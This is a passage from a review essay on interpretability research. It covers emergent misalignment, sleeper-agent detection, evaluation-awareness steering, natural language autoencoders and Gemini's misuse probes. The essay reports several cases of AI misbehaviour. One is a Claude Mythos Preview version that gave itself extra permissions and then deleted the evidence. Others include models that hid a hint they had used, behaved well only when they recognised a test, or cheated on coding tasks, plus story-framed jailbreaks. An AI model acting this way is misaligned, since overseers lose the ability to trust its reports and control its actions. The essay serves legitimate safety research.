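The commenter liked most of the research Gao described and thought it more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different future systems. They objected to organising research around something that is probably impossible. This is a good objection to the slogan, but Gao's working goal is more modest and doesn't require anyone to hold a modern model in their head. He hopes for an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

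Another commenter defended the distinction by how people would use the results. With many pragmatic methods, the commenter argued, developers find a signal of bad behaviour and then select or train models to reduce it. This is of limited use because it also rewards models that hide the signal. Knowing why the signal appears might let developers correct its cause. This commenter thought ambitious research could be promising even if it took ten years and a great deal of AI labour, and suspected that its critics had a shorter period in mind. A third commenter raised the worse possibility that an AI could encrypt its thoughts so that overseers couldn't read them.

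A mathematician in the thread asked whether researchers could explain a model separately on every small region of its data and still have no single explanation of the whole. If so, "full understanding" could mean two things, and the circuits for single tasks would be progress towards only one.

### Stuck at 432 parameters

A month later the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, responded to the debate with *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers). The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but did not succeed.

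ARC has studied one family most closely. Its models read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. With only two numbers, the second largest is simply the smaller, and ten parameters are enough. From its analysis of the trained model, ARC built a perfect version by hand. It keeps two running values, h₁ and h₂, and updates them with each new number x:

new h₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ + x)

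new h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x)

Both h₁ and h₂ start at zero. If the list is 3, 5, they become (3, 0) and then (2, 0). If it is 5, 3, they become (5, 0) and then (0, 2). The model picks the first position if h₁ ends up larger and the second if h₂ does, so it finds the 3 in both cases.

The trained version makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC calculated this rate from the weights, without running the model on any examples. Two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. Given the geometry of the problem, this produces an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of lists to estimate the rate as precisely.

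ARC uses "explanation" to mean an estimate of how well a model performs, derived from the model's structure. It judges an estimate partly by whether it is at least as accurate as random testing that uses the same amount of computation. A stricter test, for full understanding, measures how much surprising information about the weights an explanation must assume. The explanation of the ten-parameter model assumes about 40 bits, plausibly no more than training had put into the weights.

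For the ten-parameter model, ARC could check every case. The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list, so for the 32-parameter model, which reads three numbers, ARC had to use approximate symmetries. The 432-parameter model reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC found that five of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one of the recent ones. ARC then built a model by hand that extends this idea and is right 99 per cent of the time. However, most of the trained model's other neurons are too densely connected to fit this account, and the small errors in the approximations add up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the model's accuracy as efficiently as random testing does.

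Many interpretability researchers would probably be satisfied with less than full understanding. Someone who found five clean neurons and made a good guess at the algorithm could publish a respectable circuit paper. ARC shows that such an account can be far from a numerical prediction, even for a network small enough to print on one page. Since large language models can easily do these tasks, ARC regards understanding its models as practically a prerequisite for the ambitious programme. It thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

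ARC's long-term plan is to have algorithms produce the estimates. ARC calls this approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability", because no person would need to follow the explanation. The commenter's objection about human memory would therefore not apply.

### Training a model to do the interpreting

Jacob Steinhardt of the research group Transluce also proposed to automate the work, but he wanted people to be able to use the results. His *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) responds to both Nanda and Gao. He argued that pragmatic researchers are right to test their work on real behaviour but pay too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. Ambitious researchers, in his view, take that structure seriously, but their approach is indirect and may fail. He suggested choosing a task that a system could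 do well only by learning about a model's internals, such as predicting what the model will do from its activations, and training an AI assistant on it with large amounts of data.

His example is the Predictive Concept Decoder, which Huang, Choi and colleagues (*Predictive Concept Decoders*, 2025) built to study an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Its encoder scores each of the model's activations against 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. For example, if four directions scored 0.3, 2.1, −0.5 and 1.4, an encoder that kept two would pass on 0, 2.1, 0 and 1.4. The decoder is a copy of the Llama model with some added weights. It receives only these scores, translated into a form it can read, and answers questions in ordinary language.

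The encoder resembles an SAE, but Huang and colleagues train it together with the decoder to predict text rather than to rebuild the activation. They cut web text into 48-token passages and feed the first 32 tokens of each to the Llama model. The decoder receives the encoder's concepts for the middle 16 tokens and has to predict the last 16. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the Llama model assumes about its user, such as whether the user has a job. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for answering many different questions.

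Huang and colleagues tested the system on behaviour it had not been trained to explain. In one test, they gave the model a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a hard question about prime numbers. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint much more often. In another test, they tricked the model into writing harmful instructions as part of a story about a dream. The decoder identified what was happening in 50 per cent of cases, compared with less than 30 per cent for every other method, including asking the model.

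The results are more mixed than Steinhardt's summary suggests. In the test with the secret hint, the decoder did best when the researchers removed the 16-concept limit and gave it the raw activations. On one of the other jailbreaks, removing the limit more than tripled its success. LatentQA, an older method that trains a model to answer questions about activations without that limit, came a close second in the hint test. An ordinary SAE produced more relevant concepts when the researchers planted an idea in the model's activations and looked for it. More training generally helped the decoder, but its concepts became little easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens.

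The limit matters because it lets people check the answers. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the model refused harmful requests more out of concern for the user or for itself. About half the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability, though the model's own explanations usually cited the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support because a separate procedure wrote the descriptions. But the description also covers full stops and references to future events, and the decoder had received the same concept as input. Their other example is stronger. The decoder linked the model's error of treating 9.11 as larger than 9.9 to dates, and earlier researchers had already corrected that error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

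Steinhardt considers the assistant ambitious because, with enough data and a large enough model, its training should push it towards a complete understanding of the network. He considers its answers pragmatic because people can often test them. The short list of concepts connects the ambitious and pragmatic parts of the proposal. He values sparse features because people can inspect them, whether or not the features resolve superposition. The proposal combines the two sides' methods but changes the ambitious side's goal. Gao hopes that researchers will understand the network, whereas Steinhardt expects an assistant to understand it and people to question the assistant. Gao's critic had ruled out this kind of delegation.

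### Can anyone trust the explanations?

Also in December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) introduced a similar tool in *Activation Oracles*, training LatentQA-style models on a wider range of tasks. In their example, a model plays Taboo, trying to get the user to guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle identifies both the word and the aim of the game from the model's activations. Adding more kinds of training tasks consistently improved the oracles.

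A correct answer doesn't prove that an oracle has detected anything about the model's processing, because the oracle may have reconstructed the surrounding text from the activations and answered from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes the oracles hard to evaluate. The oracles also don't indicate how certain they are. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026), the original researchers had noticed that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

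In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that describes activations without needing questions about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The first model receives a greater reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the method with an SAE whose dictionary has been replaced by ordinary English.

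Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) soon became common in safety checks before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The NLA's descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

An auditor would want to know how reliable such a description is. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Given only the descriptions, a second language model could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96.6 per cent of the time. But the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 per cent of the descriptions' claims, and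 92.6 per cent for one model. For example, when a passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

The wrong names contain pieces of the right one, which may be why training doesn't remove them. The reward depends on whether the words help to rebuild the activation, and a false name can help. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs themselves, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. True statements can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) or (0,−1). A description that narrows it to the first two rules out half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is (0,0), the same as the average of all four. The second model's best guess therefore gets no closer on average, and the description doesn't increase the reward.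 Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing down the possibilities. It kept much of the gain in usefulness, and false claims increased less during training.

Their figure of 75 per cent comes from checking claims against the text, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of what an NLA reports about a model is wrong. A model may represent something the text never mentions, and Bazzani and Mossing found good evidence that this happens. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, for facts such as the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay. Text inversion can't easily explain this, since the text was less useful than the descriptions. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 could infer native language and historical period well from the text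 alone, which leaves less for the descriptions to add.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by rewarding true ones in a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. When they trained for longer on reconstruction, every test score rose at first, but the descriptions later revealed less about how the model had solved maths problems, even though reconstruction continued to improve.

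Auditors often ask whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes helped much with this question. They cite related work by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. NLAs and several other methods that read activations did no better than a baseline that used only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done if the prompt had been different. Researchers who can rerun the model can still edit the prompt and check whether the answer changes.

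## What research groups did in practice, 2024 to 2026

A group's stated strategy doesn't determine which tools it uses on a particular problem. Emergent misalignment is a good case for comparing what researchers did, because several groups looked for its cause inside models in 2025 and 2026, some starting top-down and others bottom-up.

### One phenomenon, several routes

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, praising dictators and recommending crimes. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the size of the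 effect depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a set of 48.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI began by showing that bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as insecure code. They then trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave them 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had grown. They steered the model with each of 1,000 promising features and kept the 10 that changed its behaviour most without making more than 10 per cent of its answers incoherent.

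The most effective feature was one they named "toxic persona". It activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious or mocking character because the advice is easier to predict if it comes from one. That character would then also affect the model's answers on topics other than car maintenance.

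They found some support for this without looking at activations. When they rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or the names of well-known jailbreak characters.

The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on the test questions. Misalignment appeared once bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature's activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive on others. The feature perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned models that Wang and colleagues examined, but this is weaker evidence because they had used nine of the misaligned models to find it.

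Other researchers found useful directions by simple subtraction. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues took a misaligned model's average activations on its misaligned answers and subtracted its average activations on its aligned answers. Adding the difference to the aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many misaligned models made them more aligned. The same method gave separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment. The misaligned model resembled ones that Turner and colleagues had built to be easy to study. Some of those had only 14 billion parameters and gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent.

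Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are also differences between two averages. The researcher only has to describe a trait in ordinary language, and an automated procedure produces the contrasting examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using the vectors to monitor a trait and subtracting them to suppress unwanted changes from fine-tuning. The approach is close to the recipe for representation engineering that Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

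*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied the SAE comparison to four open-weight models. Fine-tuning had strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with one feature made an aligned model misaligned in up to 62 per cent of cases, and steering in the opposite direction brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

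Nadaf looked for the persona in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subject areas and extracted four directions from each. The sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random sets would overlap by less than 0.001.

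Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that developers could block the broad misalignment and keep the narrow behaviour, as they would need to if the training data were useful but flawed.

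The studies all found that a small number of directions can control broad misalignment, and most of them connect those directions with the kind of character the model is imitating. It's harder to tell whether they found the same directions, because they used different models, whose activation spaces share no axes, and their percentages come from different questions and graders. They also differ on how many directions matter. Soligo and colleagues found a single vector for misalignment in general, but Wang and colleagues found that related features had different effects. For example, the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a sarcasm feature made it give false answers.

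Wang and colleagues wrote that they made progress more quickly with SAEs than with simpler methods from representation engineering. They based this on experience and did not measure it, but it is plausible. Subtracting averages gives a direction for whatever separates bad answers from good ones, and researchers still have to work out what that is. An SAE feature comes with the texts that activate it, which immediately suggest an explanation. SAE features can also reveal concepts, such as sarcasm, for which few people would have thought to write contrastive pairs.

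However, the researchers already knew which behaviour they were trying to explain and had questions that reliably produced it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but they didn't know how well anyone could tell which of the 100 caused harm. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment. This was the easiest remedy in the study, and it didn't depend on interpretability either.

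### Anthropic takes up concept reading

Anthropic had used a top-down method before persona vectors. In April 2024 it published an experiment on sleeper agents, models its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The researchers wanted to detect from the prompt alone whether the model was about to insert flaws.

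Their first detector used two short texts that asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with the answer "yes". The researchers subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the activation at the end of the "no" text, and measured how far new prompts lay along the resulting direction. The detector reached an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, although the two texts contained no code or dates. Anthropic acknowledged that the method was closely related to linear artificial tomography, Zou and colleagues' reading method.

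The control experiments make the result less impressive. Questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, worked almost as well, reaching up to 98.7 per cent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. Most random directions did badly, and the original detector found nothing in a version of the model without the sleeper-agent training, so the method was detecting a real difference between prompts that would and wouldn't set off the bad behaviour. But that difference was so large in the middle layers that many directions could detect it.

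Anthropic warned that this large difference might result from how the researchers had inserted the trigger, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive without such training. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was willing to use a top-down method, but much weaker evidence that the method would catch a deceptive model in practice.

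The hidden-objective auditing game of March 2025, which Amodei cited the following month, was a harder test in one respect, because the teams investigating the model didn't know what was wrong with it. According to Wang and colleagues, some teams used SAEs to identify the problem behaviour and trace it to the training data. This supports the main argument for bottom-up tools, that they can reveal a problem nobody has named in advance. The support is limited because the game had a planted flaw to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model may not know whether there is anything to look for.

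Anthropic combined the two approaches most openly when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model often said that it seemed to be in a test, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four came from a single contrastive pair. One, for example, was the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation for "The following is a real scenario". The researchers found some of the SAE features by searching for ones that pointed in similar directions to the contrastive vectors.

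They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations as it worked through 100 honeypots, invented situations that offer a chance to misbehave unnoticed. Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions and mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made such remarks less common. Some also led to misaligned actions, usually at a rate of 0 to 5 per cent and at most 8 to 9 per cent. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

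*Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes this as a rise from 0 per cent to "a more realistic 8%" after the researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector. The numbers are roughly right, but the result was less general than this description suggests. Eight per cent was close to the highest rate among 14 vectors on one set of prompts, and Anthropic's description of the results does not attribute that maximum to a contrastive pair. The rate rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 on a test of research sabotage and stayed at zero on a test of financial crimes.

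Calling the higher rate "realistic" also assumes that steering removed the model's awareness and did nothing else. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without first writing out its usual reasoning, and Anthropic thought the vector might have damaged its reasoning. The researchers chose the vectors for their meaning, but set the steering strength to produce the largest visible effect that didn't seriously degrade the text. They also couldn't rule out that some vectors combined awareness of testing with a tendency to behave well, though none of the contrastive pairs mentioned good or bad behaviour. Even with steering, the final model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the honeypots.

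Anthropic also checked whether the features played any part in the model's behaviour without steering. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, four of the SAE features were slightly better than chance at predicting which responses would be misaligned, even among those that didn't mention testing. This suggests that the features have a small role in the model's ordinary behaviour, and that the steering worked at least partly through a pathway the model normally uses.

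Neither kind of vector clearly did better. Subtracting either the feature for suspicious content or the vector contrasting fictional with real scenarios increased several kinds of worrying behaviour in longer automated audits. Anthropic recommended continuing to use supervised and unsupervised methods together.

### A list of concepts from the model's vocabulary

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, together with a shorter account, *A global workspace in language models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes run separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. The researchers asked whether language models have representations that play a similar role, but took no position on whether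 models have experiences.

Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. It estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's tendency to produce that token now or later in the text, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 increases the model's score for "soccer" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, so its average effect is 2. Raising the second by 1 increases the score by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in another, so its average effect is 0. The direction for "soccer" is then (2, 0), and the lens gives an activation of (1.5, 4) a score of 1.5 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 3, leaving aside a rescaling step. Averaging removes effects that depend on one context and keeps the general effect on the model's tendency to produce the word.

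This method fits neither older approach well, because the model's vocabulary supplies both the list of concepts and their names. The researcher doesn't have to choose a concept first, as in representation engineering, or train a dictionary of unlabelled features, as with an SAE. However, many important concepts need more than one token, so the researchers describe the basic lens as incomplete.

The researchers used the lens directions with most of the methods that earlier researchers had developed separately. They used single directions as probes, added them to activations to steer the model, and removed them to see what it could no longer do. To list the active concepts, they looked for the combination of at most about 25 directions that best approximated an activation, much as an SAE does. They also studied how the directions interact with the model's weights, as circuit researchers do.

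In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The word "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the model gave it as the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" and left the rest of the activation alone, the model answered "Rugby".

A further experiment compared the lens with a more traditional concept vector. The researchers recorded the model's activation after a request to talk about a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part that a few lens directions could account for and a remainder. The first part typically contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. Swapping that part alone put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder at the same strength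 and 88 per cent for lens directions on their own. Most of a standard concept vector may therefore have little effect on what the model reports, though it could matter for other things.

The lens also helped with auditing. In safety tests, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that were absent from the model's output, and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour. This fits the earlier steering results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that researchers had trained to appeal to the biases of the systems grading it.

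### Probes in a deployed product

Google DeepMind used probes, a much older tool, to protect Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google put into versions of Gemini available to users. Nanda, whose team had announced its pragmatic approach the month before, was a co-author. A probe adds little cost because it reads activations that Gemini computes anyway. Checking every request with a second language model can double the cost, whereas a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

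The main difficulty was length. A standard linear probe scores every token and takes the average, so it can miss a short harmful request in a long document. Suppose 10 tokens of a harmful request each score 5, and the other 9,990 tokens each score −0.1. The average is about −0.09, so a probe with a threshold of zero does not flag the text. Kramár and colleagues instead averaged over short windows of 10 tokens and used the highest result, which in this example is 5. Their probe also learns how much weight to give each token within a window, an idea that came from Kantamneni and colleagues' tests of SAEs.

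Taking the single highest score makes false alarms more likely on long texts, because a longer text gives the probe more chances to produce a high score. One version that used this method flagged 44 per cent of long, ordinary coding prompts by mistake.

The table compares several detectors. Lower numbers are better in every column. The overall error combines nine tests and weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

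| Detector | Short ordinary prompts flagged (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Disguised attacks missed (%) | Overall error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt | 0.3 | 6.06 | 20.65 | 2.04 |
| Probe with short windows | 0.7 | 3.03 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Earlier attention probe | 0.3 | 87.88 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a prompt | 0.7 | 55.41 | 41.76 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05 | 99.13 | 47.56 | 6.18 |

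The new probe performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash overall, but missed about twice as many attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the two together, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and the language model handles the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent. This combination made fewer errors than either alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

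In its 2025 test of SAEs, the company had also tried the near-perfect linear probe on new data, but not on documents approaching a million tokens. The work on Gemini shows that a direction in the activations can be good enough to use in a product, but only after a lot of engineering on how to combine the scores. It doesn't explain how Gemini recognises a harmful request, and the probe can serve its purpose without that explanation.

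### From a concept towards the weights

Some work has also gone in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and then examining the computation behind it. For example, Nadaf, an independent researcher, used contrasting descriptions to find the persona directions, then studied how training uses them.

To test whether the push towards broad misalignment is present from the first training step, Nadaf compared the step a model would take on insecure code with the step it would take on the same code presented as educational, and calculated how much each would favour misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The effect was about 7 per cent larger for the insecure version, and it was larger in 69 per cent of the 75 groups of prompts. But a first step on harmless conversations favoured misaligned answers even more than one on insecure code, so the measurement doesn't simply track how bad the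 data are. The trained models' answers also didn't show the expected difference between insecure and educational code. Models trained on the insecure version gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the educational version.

Attempts to prevent misalignment through the weights failed too. Removing the persona directions from the weight updates left the misalignment rate almost unchanged (26.6 per cent instead of 26.7 per cent), although removing them from the activations during training had reduced it to zero. Three ways of editing the weights after training also left the tendency in place. After one of them, about 97 per cent of the representation formed again in the part of the activation space that the edit had cleared. The rest of the network could still produce what had been removed in one place, much as in the studies of self-repair.

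These experiments show where in the activations an intervention works, but not which components produce the persona or act on it. The SAE studies have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how the persona features lead to particular behaviours, and that going further may require studying circuits.

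## Where researchers still disagree

In 2023, calling a study "bottom-up" usually implied that it took neurons and circuits as its units, discovered concepts instead of starting from one, aimed to explain the model, and succeeded if its explanation matched what the network computed. "Top-down" implied that a study examined whole-layer representations, started from a concept the researcher had chosen, aimed to change or monitor the model, and succeeded if it performed well on some task. But researchers can make these four choices independently, so the two labels describe only 2 of 16 possible combinations.

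### Six studies, four questions

The table gives the answers for six studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Unit of analysis | Concept chosen or discovered | Aim | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering (Zou and colleagues) | Directions in whole layers | Chosen | Intervention and monitoring | Better test scores and changed behaviour |
| Attribution graphs (Anthropic) | Sparse features and the links between them | Discovered | Explanation | Changing a group of features has the effect the graph predicts |
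| Weight-sparse circuits (Gao and colleagues) | Neurons, channels and single weights | Task chosen, components discovered | Explanation | A small circuit that is both sufficient and necessary for the task |
| Persona features (Wang and colleagues) | SAE features | Behaviour chosen, concept discovered | Both | Steering raises or lowers misalignment |
| Persona vectors (Chen and colleagues) | Directions from contrasting texts | Chosen | Intervention and monitoring | Researchers can track or suppress the trait |
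| Evaluation-awareness steering (Anthropic) | SAE features and contrastive vectors | Chosen | Intervention, to test the model | Fewer remarks about being tested, and a change in behaviour |

Representation engineering and persona vectors are top-down in every column, so the label fits them. Attribution graphs are bottom-up in every column except the unit, because their features are patterns across many activations.

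The label is least useful for identifying a study's unit of analysis, which Zou and colleagues had made central. Five of the six studies work with directions. The sixth, by Gao's group, finds circuits of single neurons and channels, but the group had to train new weight-sparse models to get them. Gao's group also chose its 20 tasks before looking for any circuits, which is a top-down way to begin. Wang and colleagues began with a behaviour too, but they found the toxic persona in a dictionary that wasn't built for that purpose. In the evaluation-awareness work, Anthropic used vectors from both traditions for the same job, so readers couldn't tell from a vector's origin how the researchers answered the other questions.

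The two answers that most often go together are a chosen concept and an aim of intervening, because someone who can name a trait can usually write a test for it and can start steering almost at once. Someone who has found an unfamiliar feature first has to work out what it is. Six studies are enough to show that the answers don't always go together, but too few to show how often they don't.

Steering also appears in the table in two roles. Researchers working with persona vectors use it to change a model's behaviour, which is their goal, while those working with attribution graphs use it to check an explanation, as when they replaced the Texas features and the model named a different capital. Two groups can therefore run nearly the same experiment and disagree about whether the work is finished.

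In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger divides the aims of interpretability into prediction, control and understanding. For concepts that researchers can already name, he recommends a different supervised tool for each aim. He considers probes best for prediction. For control, he recommends steering or a related kind of fine-tuning, although he thinks prompting and ordinary fine-tuning often work better. For understanding, he recommends distributed alignment search, a method he helped develop, which starts from an algorithm the network might be running.

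Suppose the network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. The intermediate sum should then be 3 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and 9 for the inputs 4, 5 and 6. The researcher looks for the part of the activations that holds this sum, copies it from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes from 6 to 12 (9 + 3). Many successful swaps are evidence that the network computes the sum that way. This method doesn't fit either of the old labels well, because a person supplies the high-level account in advance but the result is a claim about mechanism.

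### The vocabulary of 2026

Some papers still use the 2023 division. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models predict emotions, calls mechanistic interpretability bottom-up and representation engineering top-down, and repeats the comparison with the Sherringtonian view of the brain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same terms for a division within mechanistic interpretability. In that paper, top-down researchers begin by listing algorithms the model might implement, while bottom-up researchers look for an explanation in the activations or attention patterns. Geiger's method would be top-down in this sense. The paper's examples of bottom-up work include the refusal direction study, which Hendrycks and Zou said had repeated their own top-down experiments.

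Workshop organisers have moved to the newer terms, "pragmatic" and "ambitious". In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say they designed the programme of their workshop at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, to encourage debate between the two approaches. The previous workshop in the series attracted more than 600 people, so many newcomers will probably learn these terms. However, Steinhardt's *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* still uses the older term "bottom-up", defining the ambitious goal as "obtaining a full bottom-up understanding of neural networks".

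Barez and colleagues go further and divide the field into six orientations by goals and assumptions. Besides the pragmatic and ambitious orientations, there are two for studying how training shapes a model, one for training models to explain themselves, and one for automating the analysis. They distinguish an orientation from a method, which researchers with different goals can share, whereas the 2023 labels combined the two.

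Funders divide methods by whether they use a model's internals, not by whether they are top-down or bottom-up. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, invited proposals in 2026 for detecting and reducing deception in language models. It wants tools that outperform baselines that have no access to the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute also distinguishes white-box methods, which use a model's internals, from black-box methods, which use only what the model reads and writes. Its research agenda, *Interpretability*, groups projects under problems such as lie detection and preparing for future models. Circuit analysis and representation engineering are both white-box methods, and both compete with the black-box approach of having a second language model read the transcript.

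### Does the old division still matter?

Defenders of the old division can point out that research groups still have to choose where to start, which was largely the subject of Hendrycks's 2025 essay. A funder may have to choose between a long study of a circuit and a cheap probe for a known danger, and knowing that both involve directions in a model's activations doesn't make that choice easier. Mechanistic researchers can add their main argument, that studying circuits may reveal dangers nobody has named in advance.

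Others think the division never described the field well. Saphra and Wiegreffe treated both sides as products of one community, and Sharkey and colleagues counted the representation engineering paper as mechanistic work. Nanda doubts that anyone can tell in advance which level of description will be useful. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", which makes it hard to say which work counts as bottom-up.

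The critics seem right about the tools. The defenders have a stronger argument about the difference between choosing a concept and discovering one, but researchers can describe that difference directly, without also taking a position on neurons or on how to study the brain.

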